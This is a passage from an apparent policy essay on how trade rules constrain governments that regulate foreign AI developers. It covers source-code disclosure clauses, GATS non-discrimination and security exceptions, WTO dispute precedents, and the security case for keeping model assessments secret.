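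The agreement's digital trade rules do not apply to government purchasing. A Canadian ministry could therefore ask for code in a contract even where Canada could not demand it by law, though few developers would agree to provide it.

The clause binds only Canada, Mexico and the United States. Japan accepted a similar one in its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States. The EU has no such agreement with Washington, and the older American trade deals with Korea and Australia have no such clause. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a source-code rule in talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), to leave Congress more room to regulate technology companies.

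A host that stays within the rule may still be accused of forcing technology transfer. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer called two EU decisions on Google's Android and search services "a de facto forced technology transfer". A demand for test transcripts could provoke the same complaint, which gives a host another reason to leave training techniques out of its requests.

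### Treating foreign developers alike

Nearly all countries belong to the WTO, whose General Agreement on Trade in Services covers most services sold across borders. Paid access to a model on a foreign server probably counts as such a service. Article II requires a member to treat service suppliers from one foreign country no less favourably than similar suppliers from any other. Article XVII also requires it to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones, but only in the sectors it has listed and subject to the limits it set.

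A threshold based on training compute fits these rules fairly well because it applies to American, Chinese and French developers alike. A law that required reports from Chinese developers but not from American ones would need a special justification. A host may also have trouble complying with the rules if it recognises only American evaluations. Article VII allows a member to recognise requirements that a supplier has met in a particular country, but the member must give other countries an adequate chance to show that their requirements deserve the same treatment.

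It is less clear whether a host may be stricter with developers whose home governments refuse to share information. Argentina treated service suppliers more harshly if they came from countries that did not exchange tax information with it. Panama complained, and a WTO panel found in 2015 that Argentina had broken Article II. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2016 because the panel had not properly established that the suppliers were alike, so it remains unsettled whether such treatment breaks the article. A host would be safer asking each developer for the missing evidence than penalising all developers from one country.

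The agreement has exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health, as long as the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily. Its security exception, Article XIV *bis*, also helps the home government by letting any member withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could rely on this to keep an NSA assessment from the EU, but the wording protects governments and does not obviously excuse a company from a host's reporting law.

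Trade law offers limited protection to either side. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the quorum to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing.

### Security at home and protection abroad

The American government has a serious argument for control. A model that can find unknown software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and governments have restricted exports of such dual-use technology for decades. The Congressional Research Service points out that the sensitive model details held in American systems could attract attackers, and copies sent abroad would give them more targets.

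A host government needs the same information for its own defence, because an attacker may use a model that the United States has already allowed on sale to find a flaw in the host's systems. The host also has no say in American elections or the American review, so it cannot assume that the United States will give its safety much weight. In June, neither American voters nor foreign governments received a detailed public explanation before the models became unavailable.

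A home government's security argument for secrecy is strongest for working attack code. It is much weaker for the fact that a model crossed a danger threshold or that a host's software needs repair, because officials can disclose those facts without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack. Security also does not justify a steel tariff imposed in response to a fine for a late safety report. A home government that cites security for both secrecy and such a tariff gives hosts reason to doubt its need for secrecy, because they cannot see the evidence and know that the government has companies to protect.
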